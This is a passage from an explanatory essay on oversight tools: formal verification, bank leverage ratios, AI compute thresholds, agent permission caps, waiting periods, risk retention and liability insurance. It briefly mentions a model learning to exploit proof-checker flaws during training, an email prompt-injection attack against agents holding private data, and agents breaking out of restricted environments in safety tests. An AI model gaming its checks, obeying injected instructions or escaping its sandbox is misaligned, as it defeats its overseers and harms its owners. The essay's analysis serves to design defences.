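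A proof about a waterfall assumes that the loan file is true, and Tricolor's lenders wrongly made that assumption. The proof also assumes that the computer runs the program faithfully. AI agents recently wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, together with a Lean proof that compressing and then decompressing a file always restores the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan reports testing the program on many generated inputs. He found no errors in the proved code, but he found two bugs that no proof covered, a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs and a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive files.

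The part of Lean that checks proofs is small, and other programmers have written independent versions of it, so an overseer can run a proof through several. Lean can also list every unproved assumption behind a result, which would expose a proof that assumes its own conclusion. These precautions matter more when an AI system writes the proof, because a model rewarded for accepted proofs during training can learn to exploit a flaw in the checker or a gap in the specification.

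### Where proof works, and where it does not yet

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, are good candidates for machine checking because their task has an exact definition, which is that the translation must behave as the original does. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, the few mistranslations they found were in parts the proof did not cover.

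This method used to require so much labor that only a few critical programs were verified this way. The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. AI is now removing that obstacle. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but only 27% in Lean. Current models can probably do better, since these results predate the proofs of 2026. However, the tasks involved short programs whose specifications already existed.

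| Artifact | What a proof can establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The conclusion follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Compiler | The output behaves as the source code does | Whether the source code does the right thing |
| Payment contract | Cash always follows the stated rules | Whether the rules are the agreed ones and the loans are real |
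| Limits on an AI agent | The agent can never exceed certain permissions | Whether the permitted actions are safe |
| The agent's own decisions | Very little so far | Nearly everything |

The owner of an AI agent that runs a company's purchasing wants good prices, reliable suppliers and no embarrassment, but nobody can write those wishes as logic or list every situation the agent might face. The agent's neural network is also far too large for current verification methods. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that networks for avoiding aircraft collisions had useful properties, but each network had only 300 hidden units, while a language model has billions of parameters.

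Engineers can instead verify the ordinary software around the agent. They could prove that no payment above $10,000 leaves the company without a manager's signature, whatever the agent does. A fraudulent email could still cause the agent to send $9,000 to the wrong supplier.

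## Capping size without judging content

A person can set a $10,000 limit on an agent's payments without understanding the agent. Bank regulators use a similar limit, the leverage ratio, which restricts how much a bank can own for each dollar of its capital, whatever it buys. A supervisor can apply it without a rating, a risk model or an opinion about which designs are simple.

### One balance sheet, two requirements

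A bank's capital is mostly money that its shareholders have put in or left in the business, and it takes losses before depositors do. Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, set out the two ways of measuring whether a bank has enough:

risk-weighted ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

leverage ratio = capital / total exposure

Total exposure counts every asset at its full value. Under the international rule adopted after the crisis, it also counts many commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet.

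Suppose a bank has $50 of government bonds, $30 of home mortgages and $20 of company loans, with risk weights of 0%, 50% and 100%. The table assumes minimums of 8% for the risk-weighted ratio and 4% for the leverage ratio, and treats all capital as the same kind.

| The bank's $100 of assets | Risk-weighted assets | Capital under the risk-weighted rule | Capital under the leverage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
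| As described | $35 | $2.80 | $4.00 |
| AAA tranches replace the mortgages | $26 | $2.08 | $4.00 |
| Company loans replace $15 of the bonds | $50 | $4.00 | $4.00 |

The bank has to meet both requirements, so it needs $4.00 of capital in every row. Swapping mortgages for AAA tranches lowers only the risk-weighted requirement, and a low estimate from an internal model would not reduce the leverage requirement either.

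The last row shows the weakness of the leverage rule. The bank has moved $15 from government bonds to company loans, which are riskier and pay more, without needing more capital. Moving more than $15 would require extra capital, because the risk-weighted requirement would then be the higher of the two.

### Why a cruder rule can do better

In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argue that the leverage ratio's crudeness can be an advantage. Their title refers to a dog that catches a frisbee by keeping its angle of gaze constant as it runs, without solving equations of flight.

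The argument starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. If a regulator knew the probability of every loss, the best rule would use all of that information. In practice someone has to estimate the probabilities from past data, and a model with many adjustable parameters will fit accidents of the sample as well as lasting patterns. Haldane and Madouros estimate that a large bank's models can have up to several million parameters. Banks typically estimated their credit models from 20 to 30 years of data, which is barely one crisis cycle, and their trading models from less than five.

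Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, state the trade-off as a formula:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between a method's average estimate and the truth, and variance is how much its estimates change from one sample to the next. A rule that gives every asset the same weight is biased, since a government bond is safer than a loan to a struggling company. But the rule has no variance, because nobody estimates the weights from data. When data is scarce, a detailed model's variance can cause more error than a crude model's bias.

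A complex model can need centuries of data to outperform a simple one. Haldane and Madouros generated artificial share prices from a known equation and had imaginary investors estimate it. The correct form of the equation began to outperform a much simpler one only with more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years of trading. They also cite research in which dividing money equally among 25 investments did better than a standard optimization method unless the investor had over 3,000 months of data.

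Aikman and colleagues applied the idea to bank capital. They simulated defaults on a large bank's company loans by drawing ten-year blocks from bond records for 1920 to 2011. The simulated bank estimated default probabilities from the previous five years, the shortest period that Basel II allowed, and put them into the Basel II capital formula. Losses should have exceeded its capital in one year out of 1,000, but they did so about ten times as often. Under the fixed weights of the 1988 accord, losses never exceeded capital in the simulation.

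Part of this success came from requiring more capital, since the model-based requirement was only about two-thirds as high on average. To control for this, Aikman and colleagues scaled down the fixed weights that Basel II assigns by credit rating until they required the same average capital as the model. The fixed weights still did better. The model failed because, after five quiet years, its data no longer included the bad years, so required capital fell just before the next wave of defaults.

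For the worst-rated loans, the model produced fewer and smaller shortfalls than the simpler rule, though it required two to three times as much capital. With about 20 years of data, the model came close to its intended failure rate on the whole portfolio. The simpler rule did better when the data covered few years and when defaults came in rare, large clusters. Adding a floor to the model's default estimates removed most of its failures, so a hybrid can also work. The simulation does not include attempts by banks to exploit either rule.

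### Which ratio predicted failure

Haldane and Madouros also compared the two ratios as predictors of real bank failures. They counted any global bank that needed government intervention as a failure.

| | Large global banks | Insured US banks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of banks | About 100 | About 8,500 |
| Failures | 37 | 442 |
| Did a low leverage ratio predict failure? | Yes, significant at 1% | Not significant at 10% |
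| Did a low risk-weighted ratio predict failure? | Not significant | Yes, significant at 1% |

Among the global banks, each with over $100 billion of assets, the average leverage ratio of those that failed had been 1.2 percentage points below that of the survivors, while their risk-weighted ratios had been about the same. Among the US banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio distinguished failures from survivors better than the leverage ratio did.

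Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. US banks already had a leverage limit, which may have encouraged them to hold riskier assets for a given amount of capital. The leverage ratio would then have become less useful as a warning, while the risk-weighted ratio reflected the added risk. Alternatively, small banks' businesses may be easier to model, so that finer risk weights work well for them.

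To help choose between these explanations, they tried to predict the US failures from samples of different sizes. With 100 banks, a model that combined five standard indicators did worse than any of the indicators alone, and worse than assuming the same chance of failure for every bank. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than a single measure of liquidity. Extra detail therefore did not improve predictions even among small banks, which counts against the second explanation. This evidence is indirect, since the test did not compare the two capital ratios. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio also worked less well for the American banks in their sample of 116 large banks, which gives some support to the first explanation.

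The result for global banks is weaker evidence about internal models than it seems. Aikman and colleagues point out that the banks' risk-weighted ratios for 2005 and 2006 still used the few fixed weights of the 1988 accord. The test therefore shows that equal weights beat crude weights, but not how equal weights would have compared with the banks' own estimates.

The leverage ratio also misclassified many banks. The best threshold in the larger sample, 4.15%, flagged 74% of the banks that failed but also 35% of those that survived. It would have flagged the Swiss bank UBS, whose ratio was 1.7% at the end of 2006, but missed the American bank Wachovia, which had a ratio of 5.6% and an unusually large exposure to subprime mortgages. No limit on size alone could have distinguished Wachovia from a sound bank with the same ratio.

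Regulators also have to choose the minimum leverage ratio. The Basel Committee's new minimum was 3%, which allows a bank to own assets worth 33 times its capital. Haldane and Madouros calculate that a ratio of about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms, and that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis.

### More capital, riskier assets

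Choi and colleagues examined whether banks moved into riskier assets in response to the supplementary leverage ratio, a rule that US regulators finalized in September 2014 for the largest banks. They compared the 15 banks it covered with the next 18 largest, which faced most of the other post-crisis reforms.

The average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by 0.43 percentage points relative to the comparison banks. The covered banks sold safe securities, and those closest to the limit also increased their holdings of the highest-yielding ones by about 8% relative to the comparison banks. The change began in 2014, more than three years before the rule took effect. Choi and colleagues found no similar shift in loans, perhaps because a bank can buy a riskier bond more quickly than it can find a riskier borrower.

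The banks closest to the limit also raised their leverage ratios by about 1.3 percentage points, so they had riskier assets but more capital to absorb losses. For the covered banks as a whole, the cost of insuring their debt rose relative to the comparison group, while a standard accounting measure of their distance from default did not change significantly. Share prices became less volatile at the most constrained banks. Choi and colleagues conclude that the rule limited leverage but did not clearly make the banks safer.

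European evidence is more favorable. Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang studied EU banks from 2005 to 2014 in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (2017). After the Basel Committee announced its plan for a leverage ratio, banks below the proposed minimum raised their ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. The researchers then estimated how capital and asset risk each affect a bank's chance of distress, and simulated minimum leverage ratios of 3%, 4% and 5%. The chance of distress fell in every case, even when they assumed that banks would add three times as much risk as estimated.

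They give two reasons for this. A bank that adds too much risk is constrained by the risk-weighted requirement, as in the example above, so the leverage rule works best alongside the rule it is meant to correct. Shareholders with more of their own money at stake also have less reason to gamble. But the reduction in distress comes from a simulation that combines two estimates, so it is weaker evidence than an observed fall in failures would be.

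Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena (2023), in *Leverage ratio, risk-based capital requirements, and risk-taking in the United Kingdom*, found no increase in asset risk. Compared with similar banks not subject to the rule, the covered banks slightly reduced their leverage, and insuring their debt became cheaper, especially during the pandemic.

All three studies find that capital rose or leverage fell, with no added risk or a modest amount. The American results show that banks can cancel out some of the benefit, but there is little evidence that they would cancel out all of it. Since risk-weighted rules stayed in force throughout, the studies cannot show what banks would do under a leverage cap alone.

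### Assets outside the count

A bank can also respond to a cap by owning assets in a form the cap does not count. Before 2008, large banks did this through conduits, companies they set up to buy loans and securities. A conduit paid for its purchases by selling commercial paper, a kind of debt that investors must renew every few weeks or months. The bank promised to repay those investors if they stopped renewing.

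Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez traced these arrangements in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013). Conduits held about $1.3 trillion of assets by the summer of 2007. A bank that kept $100 of company loans on its own balance sheet needed $8 of capital. If a conduit held the loans and the bank wrote its promise as a short-term "liquidity" guarantee, the bank needed 80 cents or less. Banks with less capital used these guarantees more. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators required the full amount of capital whether the bank or a conduit held the loans, banks mostly avoided conduits.

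The conduits moved assets off the banks' balance sheets but transferred hardly any risk, because the banks' promise protected investors almost as fully as if the banks had owned the loans. When investors stopped renewing the conduits' paper in August 2007, the losses fell mainly on the banks, and only about 2.5% of the paper defaulted by the end of 2008.

This study concerns capital rules in general, but the American leverage ratio of the time was no harder to get around. Acosta Smith and colleagues note that it covered only assets on the balance sheet, while the post-crisis version also covers off-balance-sheet items. A regulator can apply a size limit without judging how risky each asset is, but still has to decide what counts toward the total, and banks will look for whatever the definition leaves out.

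### The American backstop

In November 2025 US regulators loosened the leverage rule for the country's largest banking groups, effective April 1, 2026. Previously, each group's parent company needed a supplementary leverage ratio of more than 5% to pay dividends and bonuses freely, and its bank subsidiaries needed 6% to count as well capitalized. The parent now needs 3% plus half of a surcharge that rises with its importance to the financial system. The same formula applies to the subsidiaries, but the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) caps their requirement at 4%. For a subsidiary with $1 trillion of exposure, the capital requirement falls from $60 billion to at most $40 billion.

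The agencies want the leverage ratio to be a backstop that seldom determines how much capital a bank needs. When it does, according to the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), it encourages banks to take more risk and to avoid safe, low-profit business such as trading US government bonds (Treasuries). When that market seized up in March 2020, regulators had to exclude Treasuries from the ratio for a year. Stephen Miran, a Federal Reserve governor, supported the rule for this reason, but his *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025) says he would have gone further and permanently excluded Treasuries and central bank deposits from the ratio.

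Michael Barr, another governor, voted against it. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Barr (2025) puts the reduction in required capital at $219 billion, or 28%, for the bank subsidiaries, but only $13 billion for the parent companies, because they must still meet their risk-weighted requirements. The agencies find this reassuring, since capital that leaves a subsidiary generally cannot leave the group. Barr replies that parents do not always rescue their banks, and that the risk-weighted requirements could fall as well, through new rules or through the banks' own efforts to reduce their measured risk, which the leverage ratio is meant to block. He also doubts that the rule will help the Treasury market, because most trading takes place in the groups' brokerage companies and most of the relief goes to their banks.

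Some of this has begun to happen. In March 2026 the agencies proposed lower risk weights for some assets and smaller surcharges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*. Barr estimates that all the changes would cut the largest groups' capital by close to 6%, or $60 billion (National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). Campbell (2026), in *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*, reports that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision believes banks are using the room created by the eSLR reform to hold more Treasuries. Supporters predicted this for ordinary times, but the disagreement is mainly about what would happen in a crisis, and no crisis has yet tested the new rule.

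Excluding Treasuries altogether would bring back the judgment about which assets are safe that the leverage ratio was designed to avoid. In his *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Proposal* (2025), Barr warned that other countries would then exclude their own governments' debt. Treasuries can also lose value without a default. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rising interest rates cut the price of its government-backed bonds.

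In the US, small banks that qualify may choose to meet a leverage requirement alone and skip the risk-weighted calculation. After a change in 2026, all but 60 community banks can do so (Walker, 2026, *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks*). This simpler rule now matters most for the simplest banks, where it saves paperwork, but Haldane and Madouros argued that the case for relying on it grows stronger as a bank becomes more complex.

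### Counting the computation used in training

The closest thing AI law has to a size limit is the compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The comparison with leverage ratios, here and in the rest of this section, is an inference.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
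| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| California SB 53, large developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework |

A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach the EU threshold. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, and reaching California's threshold would cost about $140 million.

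Neither law stops a developer from exceeding the threshold. The thresholds determine who has extra duties, just as the line of $250 billion in assets helps determine which US banks face the supplementary leverage ratio. Under the ratio itself, a bank that doubles its assets needs twice the capital. The thresholds do not require any safeguard to grow in proportion to the model, so a developer that goes from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁷ has the same duties as before.

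In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using training compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but not as the basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. A later example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, yet training V3, the model it was built on, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold.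 This estimate applies the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token to V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or pieces of text.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer can match a two-year-old model trained with 10²⁵ operations using an eighth as many. Cheaper chips and larger budgets also push ordinary models past the threshold. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The threshold can therefore miss efficient models that are dangerous and catch large ones that are no longer remarkable. A leverage ratio does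 not become outdated in this way, because both of its parts grow with the bank. Kumar and Manning find that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

A developer can stay below a threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. It can also let the model reason for longer when people use it, since computation after training does not count toward the total, or connect several smaller models with ordinary software. These methods also have legitimate uses, but a developer near a threshold has a reason to look for more capability per operation, much as a bank at its leverage cap looks for more yield per dollar of assets.

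Lawmakers have tried to close some gaps. California counts the computation a developer uses for fine-tuning and other later changes, and the EU counts the computation used to generate artificial training data. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its abilities and number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified that way. These exceptions make the EU rule more accurate, but they require the kind of judgment that a numerical limit was meant to avoid.

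The more important difference from banking is how harm grows with size. A bank with $100 of loans can lose at most $100 on them, and doubling the portfolio doubles the possible loss. A model's danger does not grow in proportion to its compute. A model can gain a harmful ability with a small increase in size, and the damage then depends on who uses it and what it can access. A small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI accounted for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

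The proposed FRONTIER Act counts a developer's spending instead. Total spending does not shrink when training becomes more efficient, so this measure should stay useful longer. But it identifies large companies rather than dangerous models, so it would miss a small company with an efficient method.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Caps on an agent's permissions limit its actions, whatever model it runs on, and the person who sets them can cap a quantity closely related to the harm. If an agent can spend only from an account that holds $5,000, nobody can steal more than $5,000 through that account. The possible loss grows with the limit, as a bank's possible loss grows with its assets.

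A cap's effect depends on how the owner defines it. A cap of $10,000 per payment allows ten payments of $9,000, so the owner also needs a cap on the total. An agent that can start other agents may multiply its allowance unless they all draw on one budget. An agent that can sign contracts can commit the company to pay more than its account holds, much as the banks' guarantees committed them to cover their conduits.

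A cap also has to be linked to a control that enforces it automatically. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the US brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure, so a person had to notice the problem and stop it. An agent that breaks out of its restricted environment, as models did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, also escapes any limits that environment enforced.

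Access to information is harder to cap than money. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege, that every program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. This reduces the damage a faulty program can do, but counting permissions does not measure the remaining danger, because one password can be worth more to a thief than a million ordinary records.

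Permissions that are safe alone can be harmful together. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) describes an agent that can read private data, read text from strangers, and send messages outside the company. An attacker can email it hidden instructions to forward the private data. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this attack, even if nobody can predict which instructions the model will obey.

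An overseer can still check compliance with a ban on the combination without understanding the model. Haldane and Madouros favored such bans in finance, such as separating ordinary deposit-taking from investment banking, because they depend less on correct estimates. The drawback is also similar. An assistant is safer if it cannot do all three of reading email from strangers, seeing its owner's files and replying, but many people want an assistant for exactly that combination.

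Permission caps are least effective against harms that need few permissions. An agent with no money and no access to company files can still persuade a lonely user of something false. The caps also don't restrain a developer that is willing to remove them, so they are more useful to an agent's owner than to a regulator worried about that owner.

### Waiting before a model builds the next one

A waiting period limits time instead of size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), as part of a legislative plan that also includes outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A developer whose new model is much stronger than its last would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Such a law would bind both Anthropic and its competitors.

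The days in a waiting period are easy to count, but somebody has to decide when a model is "much stronger". If the law set the line at a 30% improvement on some test, a developer could make three improvements of 10%, which compound to 33%, and never have to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period would prevent this, as long as the test still measured something useful. A developer could also start using an unfinished version before the waiting period began. Regulators would struggle to detect this, because it could happen entirely inside the company.

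The value of a delay depends on what people learn during it, because waiting alone does not reduce the harm a model can do afterward. If testers have a 2% chance of finding a particular fault on any given day, they have a 70% chance of finding it within 60 days and an 84% chance within 90. If the daily chance is 0.1%, those chances drop to 6% and 9%. Waiting therefore helps most with faults that testers already know how to look for. It also gives outsiders time to prepare, for instance by repairing software that the new model could attack.

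The wait might also slow the whole development cycle. If a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days and cannot make progress without the newest one's help, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half. In practice, engineers would keep working with the older model, so the slowdown would be smaller. The slowdown would be largest for companies whose research depends most on their newest AI, the same companies Amodei's proposal is meant to restrain.

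US merger law combines a fixed delay with a decision. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the companies must keep waiting until they have supplied it and officials have had time to review it. The government can then go to court to stop the deal. Regulators overseeing a waiting period for AI would need similar powers, and testers would need access to the model. Otherwise, a developer could leave the model untouched for 90 days and then proceed with the same faults.

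## Making the maker or an insurer bear the loss

An overseer who cannot judge a product may still be able to make someone who can judge it bear the loss if it fails. A lender that will lose money on bad loans has a reason to check its borrowers, and the overseer only has to confirm that the lender still bears the loss. Before the crisis, many mortgage lenders sold nearly every loan they made and had little reason to care whether borrowers repaid. The United States and the European Union responded with risk retention rules, which require the maker of a structured product to keep at least 5% of the product's risk. One co-author of the Dodd-Frank Act called the American version "the single most important part" of the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Half Trillion Dollar Ruling* (2018).

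### A slice of everything or the first loss

The US rule, *Credit Risk Retention* (eCFR, 2014), lets the maker choose which part of a deal to keep. The maker can hold 5% of every tranche (a vertical interest), a first-loss (lowest) tranche worth at least 5% of the whole deal (a horizontal interest), or a combination of the two. EU law allows both forms and a few others, such as keeping a randomly chosen 5% of the loans.

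The choice changes how much the maker loses on a bad loan. The table uses an invented $100 pool split into senior ($80), mezzanine ($15) and first-loss ($5) tranches.

| Loss on the pool | Maker's loss with 5% of every tranche | Maker's loss with the first-loss tranche |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| $5 | $0.25 | $5.00 |
| $10 | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| $20 | $1.00 | $5.00 |

Suppose the maker could cut the pool's losses from $4 to $2 by spending 50 cents on checking borrowers' incomes. The check would save the maker $2 if it held the first-loss tranche but only 10 cents if it held the vertical slice, so it would be worth the money only with the first-loss tranche. If the maker also earns a $1 fee for arranging the deal, its losses on the vertical slice exceed the fee only when the pool loses more than 20%.

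The first-loss tranche has its own weakness. A maker that expects to lose the whole $5 would save nothing by cutting the pool's losses from $12 to $10. It may even prefer a riskier pool. A pool that is certain to lose $10 costs the maker $5, while a pool with equal chances of losing nothing or $20 has the same average loss but costs the maker only $2.50 on average.

The American rule also measures the first-loss tranche by what it is worth, while the EU rule uses its face value. If a tranche has a face value of $5 and buyers expect it to lose $2, it is worth about $3, ignoring interest. The EU rule would accept this tranche, but an American maker would have to keep a thicker one. The American approach is stricter but relies on the maker's own valuation. A maker that assumes few defaults can keep less, so the rule requires it to show buyers its method and its assumptions about defaults, recoveries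 and discount rates.

A maker could get around either rule by keeping the tranche but buying protection against its losses, so both laws restrict hedging. EU law also forbids lenders to choose loans for a pool so that the pool performs worse than comparable loans they keep.

### Who is exempt

The American duty to retain risk barely applies to the assets that caused the crisis. Osterman, Eberley and Edwards (2014) explain in *Final Rule*, a staff memo to the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, that Congress exempted home loans with a low risk of default and left regulators to define them. The regulators considered limiting the exemption to loans of no more than 70% of the home's value, made to borrowers with a good credit history. They chose instead the existing definition of a "qualified mortgage", which requires no minimum down payment. A guarantee from the mortgage companies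 Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac also satisfies the rule while the government supports them.

For commercial mortgages, the maker may have one or two outside investors take the first loss in its place. They must examine every loan before the sale and hold their share for five years, after which they can resell it only to a similar investor. This still puts the loss on someone able to judge the loans, though not on the firm that made them.

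A federal appeals court created the largest gap in February 2018, when it sided with managers of open-market CLOs, which are CDOs made of company loans bought from other lenders. These managers choose the loans and tell the vehicle to buy them, but never own them. They had told regulators that they could not afford to keep 5% and offered to keep about 0.4% to 0.5%, which the regulators refused. The court reasoned that Dodd-Frank applies to a firm that transfers assets, and that nobody can transfer or "retain" what they never held.

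The regulators had warned that a bank could now escape the duty by hiring a manager to direct a vehicle to buy loans the bank had approved. The court thought this unlikely, and noted that a bank unloading its own bad loans would still be subject to the duty. The Congressional Research Service put the CLO market at roughly $500 billion. One estimate was that the duty would shrink this market by 60% to 90%, but CLO sales rose significantly in 2017 while the duty was in force. Managers who want European investors still have to arrange for someone to keep 5%, because EU law bars institutions there from buying a deal unless someone does.

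### Did exposure improve the loans?

In *Design of Financial Securities*, Taylor Begley and Amiyatosh Purnanandam (2016) studied deals from before the duty existed. They followed about 500,000 mortgages, from deals sold in 2001, 2002 and 2005, until the end of 2011. They used credit scores, loan sizes and other facts that buyers could see to predict how many borrowers in each pool would fall three months behind, and compared the prediction with what happened.

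In pools with an above-median first-loss tranche, the share of delinquent loans was 1.8 percentage points lower than those facts predicted, against an average of 28%. The size of the mezzanine tranche made no difference. The effect was concentrated in pools with many loans made without proof of income, and it was stronger where the seller had made many of the loans itself. Sellers have the greatest information advantage over buyers in those pools. Buyers also paid more for securities with the same rating when the first-loss tranche beneath them was larger. An earlier draft (Begley and Purnanandam 2013) reported the same pattern for foreclosures.

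These sellers chose the size of the tranche they kept, so a large one could signal good loans, as in DeMarzo's model. If the law makes everyone keep 5%, buyers can no longer learn anything from the amount, and the requirement helps only if it makes lenders more careful. The study cannot show that it would. The researchers also could not be sure that sellers kept the first-loss tranche, though they argue that the likely buyers, such as hedge funds, would have been hard to fool.

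In *How Important Is Having Skin in the Game?* (2012), Cem Demiroglu and Christopher James found that mortgage securities had lower losses when the company that made the loans was affiliated with the one that packaged or serviced them. An affiliated lender's corporate group would lose money if the loans failed. But affiliation also lets the two companies share information, so better incentives may not fully explain the lower losses.

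Only Craig Furfine's later paper, *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (2020), tests the legal duty itself. He compared commercial mortgages made before and after the rule took effect in December 2016. The later loans were smaller relative to the property's value, and the properties earned more relative to the payments due. Borrowers also paid markedly higher interest, which is a cost of the rule. Other changes in the property market could account for part of the difference, and safer terms do not guarantee fewer defaults. Still, the result points in the same direction as the two earlier studies, and lenders control the terms that changed.

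### Banks that believed in their own products

Some of the largest makers of CDOs kept far more than 5% and were ruined anyway. Isil Erel, Taylor Nadauld and René Stulz estimated US banks' holdings of highly rated tranches in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much across Banks?* (2014). The typical bank held almost none, but some large banks held more than their core capital. Banks that securitized more loans tended to hold more of these tranches, and banks with large holdings did badly in the crisis. Citigroup disclosed $43 billion of exposure to the most senior tranches of mortgage CDOs in November 2007 and needed a government rescue a year later.

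Two studies cast doubt on the explanation that the bankers who built the deals collected bonuses every year while shareholders took the eventual loss. Erel and colleagues found no support in their data for theories based on bad incentives or poor risk management. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Stulz, in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), found that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better, and possibly worse. The executives also lost large sums on shares they had not sold.

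The simplest explanation is that these banks were wrong about the tranches. Bearing the loss gives a maker a reason to use what it knows, and the mortgage lenders in the studies above knew things about their borrowers that buyers did not. That incentive does not correct an error the maker shares with everyone else, such as the belief that house prices would not fall across the whole country. If the same holds for AI, liability should discourage a developer from releasing a model with a fault it has found, but will do less about a fault that nobody at the company suspects.

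### The insurer that could not pay

Banks that did not want the risk of their senior tranches could pay someone else to take it. The biggest seller of this protection was American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps on the tranches for a small yearly fee. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that AIG's credit protection business grew from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007. About $78 billion of this covered CDOs with mixed pools, mostly exposed to subprime mortgages. Much of the rest went to European banks, which used the protection to lower their capital requirements.

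At an illustrative fee of 0.12% a year, $78 billion of protection would bring in about $94 million. A 1% loss would cost $780 million, more than eight years of fees. An insurer has to hold reserves for such a loss, but the subsidiary was not legally an insurance company, and no insurance regulator required it to hold them against the swaps. In August 2007 the subsidiary's head, Joseph Cassano, told investors that he could not picture any reasonable scenario of "losing one dollar in any of those transactions."

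In early 2006, more than a year before the mass downgrades, AIG decided to stop selling protection on new subprime CDOs because its staff distrusted the lending behind them. But it kept the swaps it had already sold. These required AIG to hand over collateral if the tranches lost market value or if AIG's own credit rating fell, and both happened. In September 2008 AIG ran out of cash, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. Government commitments eventually reached about $182 billion.

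AIG needed a rescue partly because of the swaps and partly because it had lost heavily by lending out securities and investing the cash it received in mortgage products. The Federal Reserve later made a profit selling the CDOs it took over, so the final losses were smaller than 2008 prices implied. But the banks had bought protection against a crisis, and when one came, AIG could pay them only with public money.

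### Insurance in place of hired auditors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes in AI Frontiers that the largest AI developers be required to carry liability insurance. The insurer would do the job that pending bills give to auditors chosen by the developer.

The government would set a minimum amount of coverage, and an insurer would examine the developer, set a premium, and pay if the developer's AI harmed someone. The insurer could hire the same specialists an auditor would, or pay an outside firm that reported to it. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, the release of a model's weights, or abilities beyond those already tested would require a new assessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would reward openness.

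Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894, backed by fire insurers who lost money when buildings burned. He contrasts this arrangement with rating agencies. A developer could still look for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that charges too little still has to pay the claims, while an agency that gave a generous rating kept its fee.

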